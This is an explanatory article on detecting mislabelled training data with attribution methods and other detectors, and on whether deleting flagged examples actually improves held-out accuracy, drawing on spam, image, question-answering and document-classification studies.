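# Does removing flagged training data improve a model? Noise-detection precision and held-out accuracy

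## Flagging training data and measuring what its removal does

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples that each pair an input (an email, a photograph, an app's store page) with a label (spam, dog, removed). People and automatic pipelines sometimes assign wrong labels, and a model that fits these labels can repeat the mistakes. An attribution method scores each training example by its estimated effect on the trained model's behaviour, and people often use these scores to look for bad data. A flagged point is a training example that a detector marks as suspect, in this case because its score is extreme. Whoever maintains the data can then delete the flagged points, or correct their labels, and retrain the model.

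Researchers can check whether removing flagged data worked by counting how many of the flagged labels were wrong, or by comparing the model's error on new data before and after the removal. Papers on detection often report only the count, which is not enough to tell whether the model improved.

### Loss, validation and test data

Fitting a model means adjusting its numerical parameters until the average loss over the training set is small. The loss measures the mismatch between the model's output and the recorded label. For a classifier, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded label, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. A large network can reach a training loss close to zero even when the labels are random, so a low training loss is poor evidence that the model will do well on new data.

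Measuring the effect of removing flagged data requires held-out error, the error on examples not used for training. It is called validation error if those examples guided any choice, such as the learning rate or the number of flagged points to delete, and test error if they guided none. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) describes a split of 870,514 apps into all three sets, with 261,155 set aside for testing, then 261,111 of the rest drawn for validation and the remaining 348,248 used for training. If someone tries five deletion thresholds and keeps the one with the best test accuracy, the test set has become a validation set, and that accuracy will tend to overstate how well the method works.

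### Three kinds of label noise

The noise rate is the share of training examples whose recorded label differs from the correct one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines the three usual models of how wrong labels arise.

Under uniform (or symmetric) noise, every label has the same chance δ of flipping, and it flips to each of the other K − 1 classes with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, a photograph of a dog has a 2.2% chance of being labeled "cat" and the same chance of being labeled "truck". Under class-dependent noise, the probabilities depend on the true class, so a K × K table of flip rates describes the noise. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) gives the example of a leopard, which annotators are more likely to label a jaguar than a bathtub. Under instance-dependent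 noise, the probabilities also depend on the individual example. For example, Islam and colleagues turned down the contrast in a photograph of a dog until the fur and snout disappeared and the silhouette could pass for a black cat. Other dogs in the same dataset keep their correct labels.

Most real noise is probably closer to the last two models, which *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes as more realistic. Many experiments use uniform noise because it is easy to generate and the experimenter knows every correct label. The choice of noise model affects results even at a fixed noise rate. Islam and colleagues found that two training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels failed under some of their corruption-based noise, but not under comparable levels of noise from fallible raters.

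In some datasets, nobody can tell which labels are wrong. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues write that flagging is "a suspicion, not a verdict" because "removed" in the Google Play data means that an app had disappeared by a second observation, and the data do not record whether Google took it down or its developer withdrew it.

### How attribution methods score an example

The direct way to measure the effect of one training example is to delete it, retrain, and see how the loss changes elsewhere. Doing this for n examples takes n retrainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. They suppose that the example z gets a little extra weight ε in the training objective, work out how the best parameters shift in response, and then work out how that shift changes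 the loss on a test example:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,g(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} g(z)$$

Here:

- z is the training example and z_test the test example, each an input with its label.
- θ stands for the parameters, and θ̂ for the values that minimise the average training loss.
- g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, taken at θ̂: for each parameter, how fast that loss rises as the parameter rises. g(z_test) is the same for the test example. The superscript ⊤ turns the first gradient into a row, so that the whole product comes out as one number.
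- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, also taken at θ̂. It records how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to flat directions, where the other training examples put up little resistance to a shift.

Deleting z means setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −1/n times the influence. A positive influence means that z raises the test loss, so deleting it should lower the loss. Averaging the influence over many held-out examples estimates whether z is a harmful point, a training example whose removal, followed by retraining, lowers held-out error.

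The derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions, but neural networks do not. In 2017 Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small convolutional network, but they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimates with retraining from scratch and found a close match for logistic regression and a poor one for neural networks. The paper traced most of the gap to three causes: a fresh start can lead to a different solution, the usual numerical fix for the Hessian holds the parameters near their old values, and training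 normally stops before it converges. The formula therefore does not closely predict the effect of deleting flagged data and retraining a neural network from scratch.

Self-influence is the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example, calculated by replacing z_test with z in the influence formula. The result is never positive, because giving an example more weight cannot raise the model's loss on it, and detectors rank examples by the size of this result. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains why the ranking tends to find wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, nothing else in the training set lowers its loss, so its self-influence is high. A rare example with a correct label can score high for the same reason. Self-influence measures how much the model depends on an example to fit that example.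 The calculation uses no held-out examples, so whether this dependence harms predictions on other examples has to be inferred.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which tracks the course of training instead of using the Hessian. At each saved checkpoint, TracIn takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient, weights it by the learning rate, and sums the results across checkpoints. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on one example also lowered the loss on the other. An example's self-influence, its score when it is both the training and the test example, is therefore a weighted sum of its squared gradient lengths.

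Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, borrowed from the theory of cooperative games, assigns example i the value

$$\phi_i = C \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where D is the training set of n examples, S runs over every subset without i, V(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C is a constant. With C = 1/n this is the average improvement from adding i, taken over subsets of every size. The number of subsets doubles with each extra example, so the authors sample random orderings and stop each one when further additions barely matter. Since V is normally accuracy on held-out examples, a negative value is a direct estimate of harm. The examples behind V have then guided a choice, and a fair test needs others.

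### Detectors that do not use attribution

Many detectors don't estimate how an example affects the model. The simplest flags the examples with the highest training loss. A neighbour vote flags an example when most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used the five nearest apps, following an editing rule from 1972.

Confident learning uses cross-validation to get predicted probabilities for each example from a model that did not train on it. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives to that class across the examples labelled with it. An example labelled "leopard" counts as a suspected jaguar if its jaguar probability reaches the jaguar threshold and is higher than its probability for any other class that reaches its own threshold. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an example getting a particular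 wrong label depends only on its true class.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) flags examples using the model's scores during training. At each pass over the data, the method takes the model's raw score for the recorded label and subtracts the highest score among the other labels. The area under the margin is the average of these differences across passes. If a bird is labelled "dog", the other birds in the training set keep pulling the prediction back towards "bird", so the average stays low. To set a cut-off, the method moves some examples into an invented extra class, where every label is wrong by construction, and uses their averages.

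The training history matters because a network eventually fits its wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until they reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels. They then compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong label as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is chance). On a set of photographs where 40.2% of the human labels were wrong, training loss and self-influence from the final model both reached only 0.73–0.76, since the gradients used to compute self-influence shrink along with the loss. Their own score, which ignores the size of each gradient and compares its pattern with the average pattern of every class, reached 0.94–0.96. (It uses gradients but estimates no effect on the model, so it is not an attribution method in the sense used here.) TracIn over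 five checkpoints also performed well in most settings. Some of the older evidence for or against self-influence may therefore reflect how long the model had trained.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged points whose labels are wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong labels that are flagged. If 1,000 of 10,000 training examples have wrong labels, and a detector flags 1,000 examples, of which 400 have wrong labels, its precision and recall are both 40%.

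| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is 40%, because 400 of the 1,000 flagged labels are wrong. Recall is also 40%, because the data contain 1,000 wrong labels in total. Random flagging would have a precision of about 10%, so this detector is about four times as precise as chance, but most of its flags are still mistaken. Despite those mistakes, it would estimate the noise rate perfectly, since it flags 10% of the data and 10% of the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues state the general relation that the share flagged equals the noise rate times recall divided by precision.

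Deleting the 1,000 flagged points removes 600 correct examples and leaves 9,000 examples with 600 wrong labels, so the noise rate falls from 10% to 6.7%. Judging whether the deletion was worthwhile requires comparisons with training sets of the same size. The random-deletion control deletes as many examples as the detector flagged, but at random, and retrains on the rest, which here include about 900 wrong labels among 9,000. Oracle deletion removes exactly the wrong labels, leaving 9,000 correct ones, and is possible only where the correct labels are known. The available gain is the difference in held-out accuracy between training after oracle deletion and training on the original data. Debugging value is the improvement in held-out performance from acting on the flags, beyond any improvement from the random-deletion control.

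The table does not determine any of these last quantities, because two detectors could have the same four counts but differ in which 400 wrong labels they found and which 600 right ones they would throw away.

### Koh and Liang's spam experiment

Koh and Liang's 2017 experiment, which set the pattern for this literature, measured both detection and accuracy. They trained a logistic regression on the Enron1 collection, with 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails, each represented by its word counts. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415, and simulated a reviewer who checks some fraction of the training emails and corrects any flipped labels among them. The reviewer checked emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or at random. Koh and Liang repeated the experiment 40 times with a different set of flips each time.

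Two plots show the fraction of flipped labels found and the test accuracy after the corrections, each against the fraction of emails checked. Checking emails in order of self-influence did better than both alternatives. No method had access to the test data.

The plot of flipped labels found shows recall against how much the reviewer has checked, while the accuracy plot shows how well the model performs. On both plots, the three checking orders must meet once the reviewer has checked everything, because they all produce the same clean dataset. Before that point, the two plots can show different patterns. Fixing fifty flipped emails that the model had mostly ignored, for example, would raise recall but barely change accuracy. The accuracy plot is also harder to read because a single test email changes accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, whereas the error bars on the detection plot are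 too small to see.

A reviewer who finds that a flagged email is a correct training example leaves it in the training set, so a false flag only takes up the reviewer's time. A script that deletes every flagged email would remove a correct training example with each false flag. The experiment supports using self-influence to direct a human's attention, but it provides little evidence about automatic deletion.

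In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues used the same two plots for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, again with 10% of the labels wrong. TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking, while two rival methods found less than half. TracIn's recall was high, but its precision was only about 40%, because the wrong labels it found made up about 8% of the data and the flagged portion was 20%. Even a perfect ranking could not have exceeded 50% precision at that depth. The ranking is excellent for choosing which labels to review, but deleting the whole flagged portion would remove more correct labels than wrong ones.

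Later work has often left out the accuracy plot. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, corrupted 10% of labels and measured the share recovered in the top 10% to 50% of the self-influence ranking. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same noise rate and reports detection as an AUC. Bae and colleagues suggest that influence estimates for neural networks matched retraining so poorly that researchers turned to recovering corrupted examples as a substitute test. Mucsányi and colleagues point to an experiment on handwritten digits in which randomly projecting gradients gave a detection AUC of 98.6%, slightly above the 98.2% from a method that carefully approximates the Hessian. Detection is therefore a loose test of influence estimates, since a method can evidently find wrong labels without estimating well what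 removing them would do.

### The inference from flags to a better model

The step from a good detection score to a recommendation to delete rests on four premises:

1. The flags are mostly right.
2. Wrong labels raise held-out error.
3. Deleting the flagged points removes more harm than information.
4. The held-out score reveals the gain.

If all four premises hold, deleting the flagged points improves the model and the measurements show the improvement. Deletion can also help when a premise is false. The detector in the table fails the first premise, with 40% precision, but deleting the points it flags might still improve the model if the wrong labels do enough damage and the 600 correctly labeled examples are redundant. A detection score alone therefore can't establish whether deletion helps.

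The second premise has the most direct support. When Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels in 2020, test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. For each image, they used the wrong label that a trained model scored highest, which may do more damage than a random wrong label. In 2026 Li and colleagues found that pretrained image models also lose accuracy when trained on wrong labels, and recover some of it when retrained without the flagged examples. These results are averages over whole sets of wrong labels, so a given wrong label may still do no measurable harm.

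Pleiss and colleagues assume the second premise and its counterpart, that correctly labelled examples, easy or hard, help the model generalise and mislabelled ones hurt it. On that basis they use test error as a stand-in for detection quality, inferring better flags from a better model. This shortcut is reasonable if the assumption holds for nearly every example. But the assumption is not enough to support the third premise, which compares the harm in the deleted wrong labels with the information in the right ones deleted with them. The precision at which the two balance, the break-even precision, depends on the dataset and the model.

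The fourth premise is about how accuracy is measured. In the Google Play data, the test labels come from the same process as the training labels. A spam app that Google has not yet caught is labelled "stable" in either set, so a model that correctly recognises it as a violation is marked wrong on the test set. Cleaning the training set could therefore make such a model better at predicting policy enforcement but worse on the test set. A smaller problem is that, even with clean test labels, training the same network twice on the same data usually gives slightly different accuracies. A gain of a few tenths of a point can be indistinguishable from that variation unless the experimenter repeats the run.

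## Wrong labels, rare examples and harmful points

A detector can flag a training example because its label is wrong. It can also flag an atypical example, one that little else in the training set resembles, even if its label is correct. Neither a wrong label nor atypicality is enough to make an example a harmful point.

Anyone with the example and the labelling rules can in principle judge whether the label is wrong. Whether the example is atypical depends on the rest of the training set. Whether it is harmful also depends on the held-out data, so the same example can be harmful for one use of a model and helpful for another.

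### Cases where the properties come apart

A wrong label may do no measurable harm if most similar examples share a different label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which models learn to sort into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The text of 494 pages contains the phrase "image not available". These pages are placeholders for missing documents, and 375 are labelled "advertisement". No category really fits a placeholder, but the other 119 labels also contradict the majority. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set, including the 11 with a different label. Nobody retrained without the contradicting labels, but deleting them could hardly have changed predictions that were already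 unanimous.

A detector might still flag one of the contradicting labels. A large network can fit a single odd label by relying on a speck or tilt found only in that scan. The label then has high self-influence, although it barely affects predictions for the other copies.

The opposite case is a correct label on the only example of a rare subtype. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, searched for such examples in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They found 1,298 test images that each depended on a single training image. Training on that image raised the chance of a correct prediction by at least 15 percentage points, and no other training image they selected had so large an effect. In most of these pairs, the two photographs look like each other but unlike the rest of their class. Deleting the training image would make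 the model worse, even though its self-influence is high.

A correct label can also do harm if the model will face data that differ from its training data. Natural Questions is a dataset of real Google queries, each with a Wikipedia passage and a short answer, which is left empty if the passage contains none. An empty answer can be correct under the dataset's rules, but a model that learns to leave questions unanswered may do badly on trivia questions, which all have answers. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, deleted the 10% of Natural Questions training examples with the highest self-influence and retrained a language model. Its F1 score (the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, out of 100) on the trivia dataset TriviaQA rose from 20.55 to 21.85. Deleting only 5% raised it to 23.52. On the Natural Questions test set, the 10% deletion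 lowered F1 from 63.97 to 63.06.

The paper did not test whether empty answers caused the difference, and it had no random-deletion control. It also reports the best of three ways to compute self-influence for each result, so the deleted examples may differ between the two comparisons. But expert annotations of a small sample, discussed below, suggest that few of the deleted examples had wrong answers.

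### Why wrong labels and rare examples both have high self-influence

Feldman and Zhang measure self-influence in terms of accuracy instead of loss, and call it memorisation. For training example i, with input x_i and recorded label y_i, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where h_S is a model trained on the full training set S, and h_{S∖i} is a model trained on everything except example i. The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the initial parameters.

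A large network fits almost every label in its training set, so the first probability is usually close to 1. Memorisation is then roughly 1 minus the chance that a model trained on everything else would predict the recorded label. This chance is low for a bird labelled "dog", because other birds are labelled "bird", and for the only photograph of a rare subtype, because the model has no other examples of it to learn from. The formula does not include the correct label, so both examples can score near 1.

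*Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that examples with randomly flipped labels differ from one another as well as from the correct ones, so a model must fit each one separately. A model must also fit rare correct examples separately. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models on random 80% subsets of a dataset in which the digit 9 was rare. The ten most memorised examples of a 9 each appeared exactly once in the full training set.

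Feldman argued in 2019 that a learning algorithm often cannot tell rare examples from errors. In his theoretical model, the data come from a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, and a model can do well on a subpopulation only if it has seen a member of it. A training example that fits nothing else could be the only member of a rare subpopulation or an error. When rare subpopulations make up much of the data, an algorithm that does not memorise such examples loses accuracy on all those subpopulations. To get close to the lowest possible error rate, it has to memorise the useless examples as well as the useful ones.

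More data can separate the two cases. *APEX* (2026) summarises earlier work linking atypical but valid examples to reducible uncertainty and noisy ones to irreducible uncertainty. If someone collects ten more photographs of the rare subtype, the original stops being an outlier, whereas ten more correctly labelled birds make the "dog" label stand out more. A person can often tell which case it is with less effort by looking at the flagged example.

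Detectors that do not use attribution can also confuse examples from minority classes with mislabelled ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested detectors based on training loss, the area under the margin and confident learning, and counted the minority-class examples they removed. Calibrating the model, so that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, helped the detectors distinguish these examples from mislabelled ones, but a simpler adjustment of the probabilities did not.

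Estimates of influence on held-out examples may not isolate wrong labels either. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped some training labels and estimated how much each training example contributed to mistakes on the test set. With handwritten digits, most flipped examples appeared to make the mistakes worse, and most of the others appeared to reduce them. The separation was less clear with chest X-rays, where many unflipped examples also appeared harmful. Some of them may really have been harmful, or had errors of their own. The scores covered only test images that the model got wrong, so an example could appear harmful while helping on other images.

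### What happened when memorised examples were removed

Measuring memorisation by deleting one example at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), each on a random 70% of the training set. A given ImageNet photograph was in the training data of about 1,400 models and absent from that of about 600. Its estimated memorisation is the share of the 1,400 that predict its recorded label, minus the share of the 600 that do. The same runs give this estimate for every training example, and they also give an estimate of each training example's influence on each test example.

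About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Those with scores near 1 were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Deleting the 32% and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for deleting the same number at random. The deletion's debugging value was therefore about −0.8 points. Feldman and Zhang think this is probably because most randomly chosen images are easy and the model can do without them.

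These figures cover all the memorised images, including some with wrong labels, and deleting only the mislabelled ones might have helped. The effect of deletion could also differ on a noisier dataset, since Feldman and Zhang say their theory is about data that are long-tailed and mostly free of noise. But Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also found that deleting flagged apps lowered the model's performance on the Google Play data, where many labels may be wrong.

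In a second experiment, rare examples mainly improved accuracy on a small group of test images. Feldman and Zhang selected CIFAR-100 training images that were both memorised and influential on at least one test image of the same class. This gave 1,015 training–test pairs, so the selected images made up at most about 2% of the 50,000 training images. Deleting them lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% over 100 runs. Accuracy on the 888 test images in these pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

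This probably overstates what rare examples contribute on new data. Feldman and Zhang used the test set to choose which images to delete, and they report no random-deletion control for this experiment. The way the dataset was collected also put some near-duplicates and photographs from the same session in both the training and test sets. These pairs account for almost all of the influences above 0.4, although more than 80% of influences were smaller than that. On MNIST, a much more uniform dataset of handwritten digits, there were only 35 pairs, so a detector that flags unusual digits puts fewer useful examples at risk.

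### Why removing low-scoring examples can hurt more

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) ran a removal experiment that seems to show the opposite. They also trained a ResNet50 image classifier on ImageNet, but ranked the training images by self-influence, using an approximate influence function. They deleted equal shares of the data from the top or the bottom of the ranking and retrained. Deleting images with low self-influence reduced accuracy more than deleting those with high self-influence. They concluded that typical images, which give the model a solid basis for classification, had more incremental value than images it had to memorise.

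Feldman and Zhang compared deleting high-scoring examples with deleting random ones. Schioppa and colleagues had no random-deletion control and compared deleting high-scoring examples with deleting low-scoring ones. Both results can be true if deleting random examples does the least damage, deleting high-scoring ones does more, and deleting low-scoring ones does the most.

This order can occur because self-influence estimates the effect of deleting one example while keeping all the others, and the effect of deleting many examples together is not the sum of these individual effects. Deleting a random selection, which contains both high and low scorers, therefore need not have an effect between those of deleting either group. Suppose a class has 100 training photographs, with 30 of each of three common subtypes and ten one-offs. Suppose also that test photographs come in the same proportions,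 and that the model recognises a subtype only if it has seen at least one example.

- Deleting 30 photographs at random removes about three one-offs and leaves plenty of every common subtype, so accuracy falls by about 3 points.
- Deleting the 30 with the highest self-influence removes all ten one-offs and the 20 least typical of the rest, which costs about 10 points.
- Deleting the 30 with the lowest self-influence could remove the whole of the most uniform subtype, which costs 30 points. Each of these photographs scored low because the other 29 supported it.

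Real classes are less tidy, and neither paper tested this explanation. The rankings may also differ, because Feldman and Zhang's scores come from thousands of retrained models, while Schioppa and colleagues used a single model and kept only a few dominant directions of the Hessian. Under either explanation, deleting the top-ranked examples would reduce accuracy less if some of them had wrong labels.

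Low self-influence is not a reliable sign of usefulness either. When Schioppa and colleagues trained a translation model on the 1% of web-crawled sentence pairs with the lowest self-influence, it scored 19.6 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A model trained on the lowest 5% scored 30.3. The second model had five times as much data, which may explain part of the gap, but the pairs with the lowest self-influence were also very short, such as "Statistik Schweiz" and "Statistics Switzerland". Schioppa and colleagues suspect these pairs were too simple to teach useful translation patterns.

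### Injected and natural errors in language data

High self-influence might still be a useful warning if most wrong labels had it. Bejan and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, first with artificial errors and then with natural ones. They created the artificial errors by shuffling the answers of a random 10% of the training examples. When they ranked the training examples by self-influence, using scores from the last layers of the model, 94% of the artificial errors were in the top 30%.

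Only 29% of the injected errors were in the top 20% of the ranking, though, not far above the 20% expected from a random ranking. Most of them were therefore in the next tenth. Deleting the top fifth would have removed about six unaltered examples for every injected error. Bejan and colleagues suggest that other outliers, perhaps more harmful ones, already occupied the top of the ranking.

The test on natural errors used 205 randomly sampled examples that experts had reviewed. None of the examples that the experts judged to have a wrong label was in the top 20% by self-influence, and most were in the low and middle parts of the ranking. Examples with a wrong input, such as an unsuitable passage, were spread almost evenly across the lower 80%.

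This result comes from a small sample. The Natural Questions paper estimated that 16% of annotations were wrong, which would mean about 33 errors among the 205 examples, and some of those would be errors in the input. If only ten examples had wrong labels, a random ranking would leave all ten out of the top fifth about 11% of the time. Bejan and colleagues also counted debatable answers as correct. The result casts doubt on deleting the top-ranked examples in this dataset, but it gives only a rough idea of where natural errors usually fall in the ranking.

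One possible explanation is that natural errors resemble correct examples more than shuffled answers do. If an annotator overlooks an answer in a passage and leaves the field empty, the example looks like the many others whose fields are correctly empty. The rest of the training set then supports the wrong label, and the example's self-influence stays low. A shuffled answer usually has nothing to do with its question, so the model can fit it only by memorising it.

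Some methods can detect natural errors. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) scored examples by how much each one added to the Fisher rank, roughly the number of independent directions in the model's gradients. Human annotators had mislabeled 39.7% of the examples in one dataset, and mislabeled examples made up 94.4% of the 100 with the highest scores. The score is not an attribution method, because it measures an effect on gradients rather than predictions. Li and colleagues, whose score also uses gradients, show twelve photographs flagged in one run. The twelve were chosen only by their order in the dataset, and all of them have wrong labels. Detection may depend less on whether a person or a program introduced an error than on whether the other training examples support it.

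Bejan and colleagues also measured how much the ranking depends on the model. When they changed the batch size, the order of the data and the initial parameters, 78–88% of the top tenth stayed the same on Natural Questions. When they moved from a 220-million-parameter model to a 770-million-parameter one, the overlap was only 42–68%. An example that a small model has to memorise may therefore rank lower with a larger model, even though whether its label is correct doesn't depend on the model.

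### Errors that follow a consistent rule

RVL-CDIP is a large-scale example of label errors that reinforce one another. Seven undergraduates spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or found doubtful. Larson and Leach report that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. No category fit 5.2% of the pages, a different category was correct for 3.8%, and more than one category applied to 1.5%.

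Many of the errors went mainly in one direction. The reviewers moved 3,878 pages out of "letter", and 3,253 of these became memos, while only 92 pages went from "memo" to "letter". Confusion between invoices and budgets was also common but ran both ways, with 1,846 pages moving from "invoice" to "budget" and 1,499 moving back. The original release had no category definitions, so the reviewers had to write their own criteria, and some of these "errors" are disagreements about the boundaries between categories. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the annotators' agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement).

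Larson and Leach tested confident learning, which is not an attribution method, on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models trained on the original training labels. The reviewers had found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of these pages. Confident learning flagged between 2.2% and 6.6% of the pages, depending on the model, with a precision of 40–57% and a recall of 10.5–22.8%. LayoutLMv3, which takes the page image, the words and their positions as input, was the most accurate of the eleven models on the original labels, and its flags had the highest precision but the lowest recall.

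The low recall makes sense because LayoutLMv3 had learned to reproduce the wrong labels. On the 1,166 test pages that the reviewers moved to another category, it predicted the original, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the corrected label 15.7% of the time. It had not trained on these pages, so it must have learned the errors from patterns in other pages.

Larson and Leach did not test self-influence, but Feldman and Zhang's formula suggests how it would perform. If a model trained on the other pages predicts a page's wrong label 76% of the time, adding that page to the training set can raise that probability by at most 24 percentage points. Similar errors in the training set would then have an average memorisation score of about 0.24 or less. That is probably still higher than the average for correct labels, so ranking pages by score would find errors better than chance, but most of these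 errors would look well supported by the other pages.

Support for a label can come from the identification codes that lawyers stamped on most of the documents, because pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label. A classifier that saw only features of these codes chose the recorded category 69% of the time. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the accuracy of image models by 12–18 points on pages with no single clear category, but by only 2–4 points on the rest. The models apparently used the codes to reproduce labels that the content of the pages did not justify.

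A detector that compares each example with its neighbours has the same weakness. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) notes that a purely local detector cannot flag a data source whose labels are all wrong, because those labels are consistent with one another. Finding such errors requires outside information, such as a second source or a human reviewer with written criteria.

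The errors in RVL-CDIP were harmful even though confident learning missed most of them. Larson and Leach retrained their models after correcting the labels that had a clear replacement and removing the other problem pages. This left 296,605 of the 320,000 training pages. Accuracy rose by 2.2–2.8 points on a test set with corrected labels. On 1,002 mostly recent documents from other sources, it rose by 10.0–15.7 points for models that see only the page image and by 13.4 points for LayoutLMv3, whose gain came almost entirely from handwritten pages. The experiment does not separate the effect of correcting labels from that of removing pages. It also has no random-deletion control, but losing 7% of the training data at random is very unlikely to produce gains of this size.

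## How precise the flags must be

In a simple model with two classes and 10% of labels wrong, the break-even precision is about 30%, so deleting the points flagged by the detector in the earlier table, which has 40% precision, would help. Real data and networks violate most of the model's assumptions, but it still illustrates what the break-even precision depends on.

### What a noisy example is worth

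Suppose every label has the same chance h of being wrong, independently of the others. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved how many such examples are enough to learn from. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, goes through the proof. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with a noisy label either because the classifier is wrong and the label right, or because the classifier is right and the label wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

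$$(1-h)R + h(1-R) = h + (1-2h)R$$

As long as h is below 1/2, the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest rate of disagreement, so a learner can still look for the one that fits the labels best. But noise shrinks the gap between any two classifiers by a factor of 1 − 2h, and the number of examples it takes to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the learner chooses among M classifiers, one of which is perfect, then

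$$n \ge \frac{2}{t^2(1-2h)^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{q}$$

examples ensure that its choice has an error rate below t, except with probability at most q. Noise multiplies the requirement by 1/(1 − 2h)², which suggests that n noisy examples are worth about n(1 − 2h)² clean ones. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), which models the effect of data quality on language models, makes exactly this conversion. With 10% noise, each example is worth 0.64 of a clean one.

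Angluin and Laird's result only shows how many examples are enough. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) also proves that, for a two-class problem with d input features, no method can guarantee a given accuracy with fewer than roughly d/(1 − 2h)² examples. A simple classifier that multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results needs about that many.

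This averaging classifier shows where the formula comes from. Each right label pushes the average towards the correct boundary, and each wrong label pushes it equally far the other way. The signal is therefore proportional to the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, which is n(1 − 2h). Every example, right or wrong, also adds random variation, which grows with the square root of n. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the two, and squaring that ratio gives the effective size of the dataset:

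$$\text{effective size} = \frac{(\text{right labels} - \text{wrong labels})^2}{\text{number of examples}}$$

This is n(1 − 2h)² for the original data, and the same expression applies after some labels are deleted or changed.

### Deleting, flipping and checking

Deleting k flagged points at precision p removes pk wrong labels and (1 − p)k right ones. The effective size becomes

$$\frac{[\,n(1-2h) - k(1-2p)\,]^2}{n-k}$$

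If k is small, this is larger than n(1 − 2h)² when

$$p > \frac{1}{4} + \frac{h}{2}$$

The precision threshold is below 50% because removing one correctly labelled example and one mislabelled example leaves the signal unchanged but removes the random variation they added. The threshold rises from 25% when the data is almost clean towards 50% as the labels approach random.

A script could instead flip every flagged label to the other class, which keeps the dataset the same size. Each mistaken flip turns a right label into a wrong one and reduces the signal by twice as much as deleting the example would, so flipping helps only when p exceeds 1/2. If a reviewer checks each flag and corrects only the real errors, the signal rises by 2pk. Any precision above zero then improves the data, though the checking takes the reviewer's time.

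For 10,000 examples with 10% noise and 1,000 flags, the results are:

| Action | Right labels | Wrong labels | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the data alone | 9,000 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| Delete 1,000 at random | 8,100 | 900 | 5,760 |
| Delete the flags, 20% precision | 8,200 | 800 | 6,084 |
| Delete the flags, 40% precision | 8,400 | 600 | 6,760 |
| Flip the flags, 40% precision | 8,800 | 1,200 | 5,776 |
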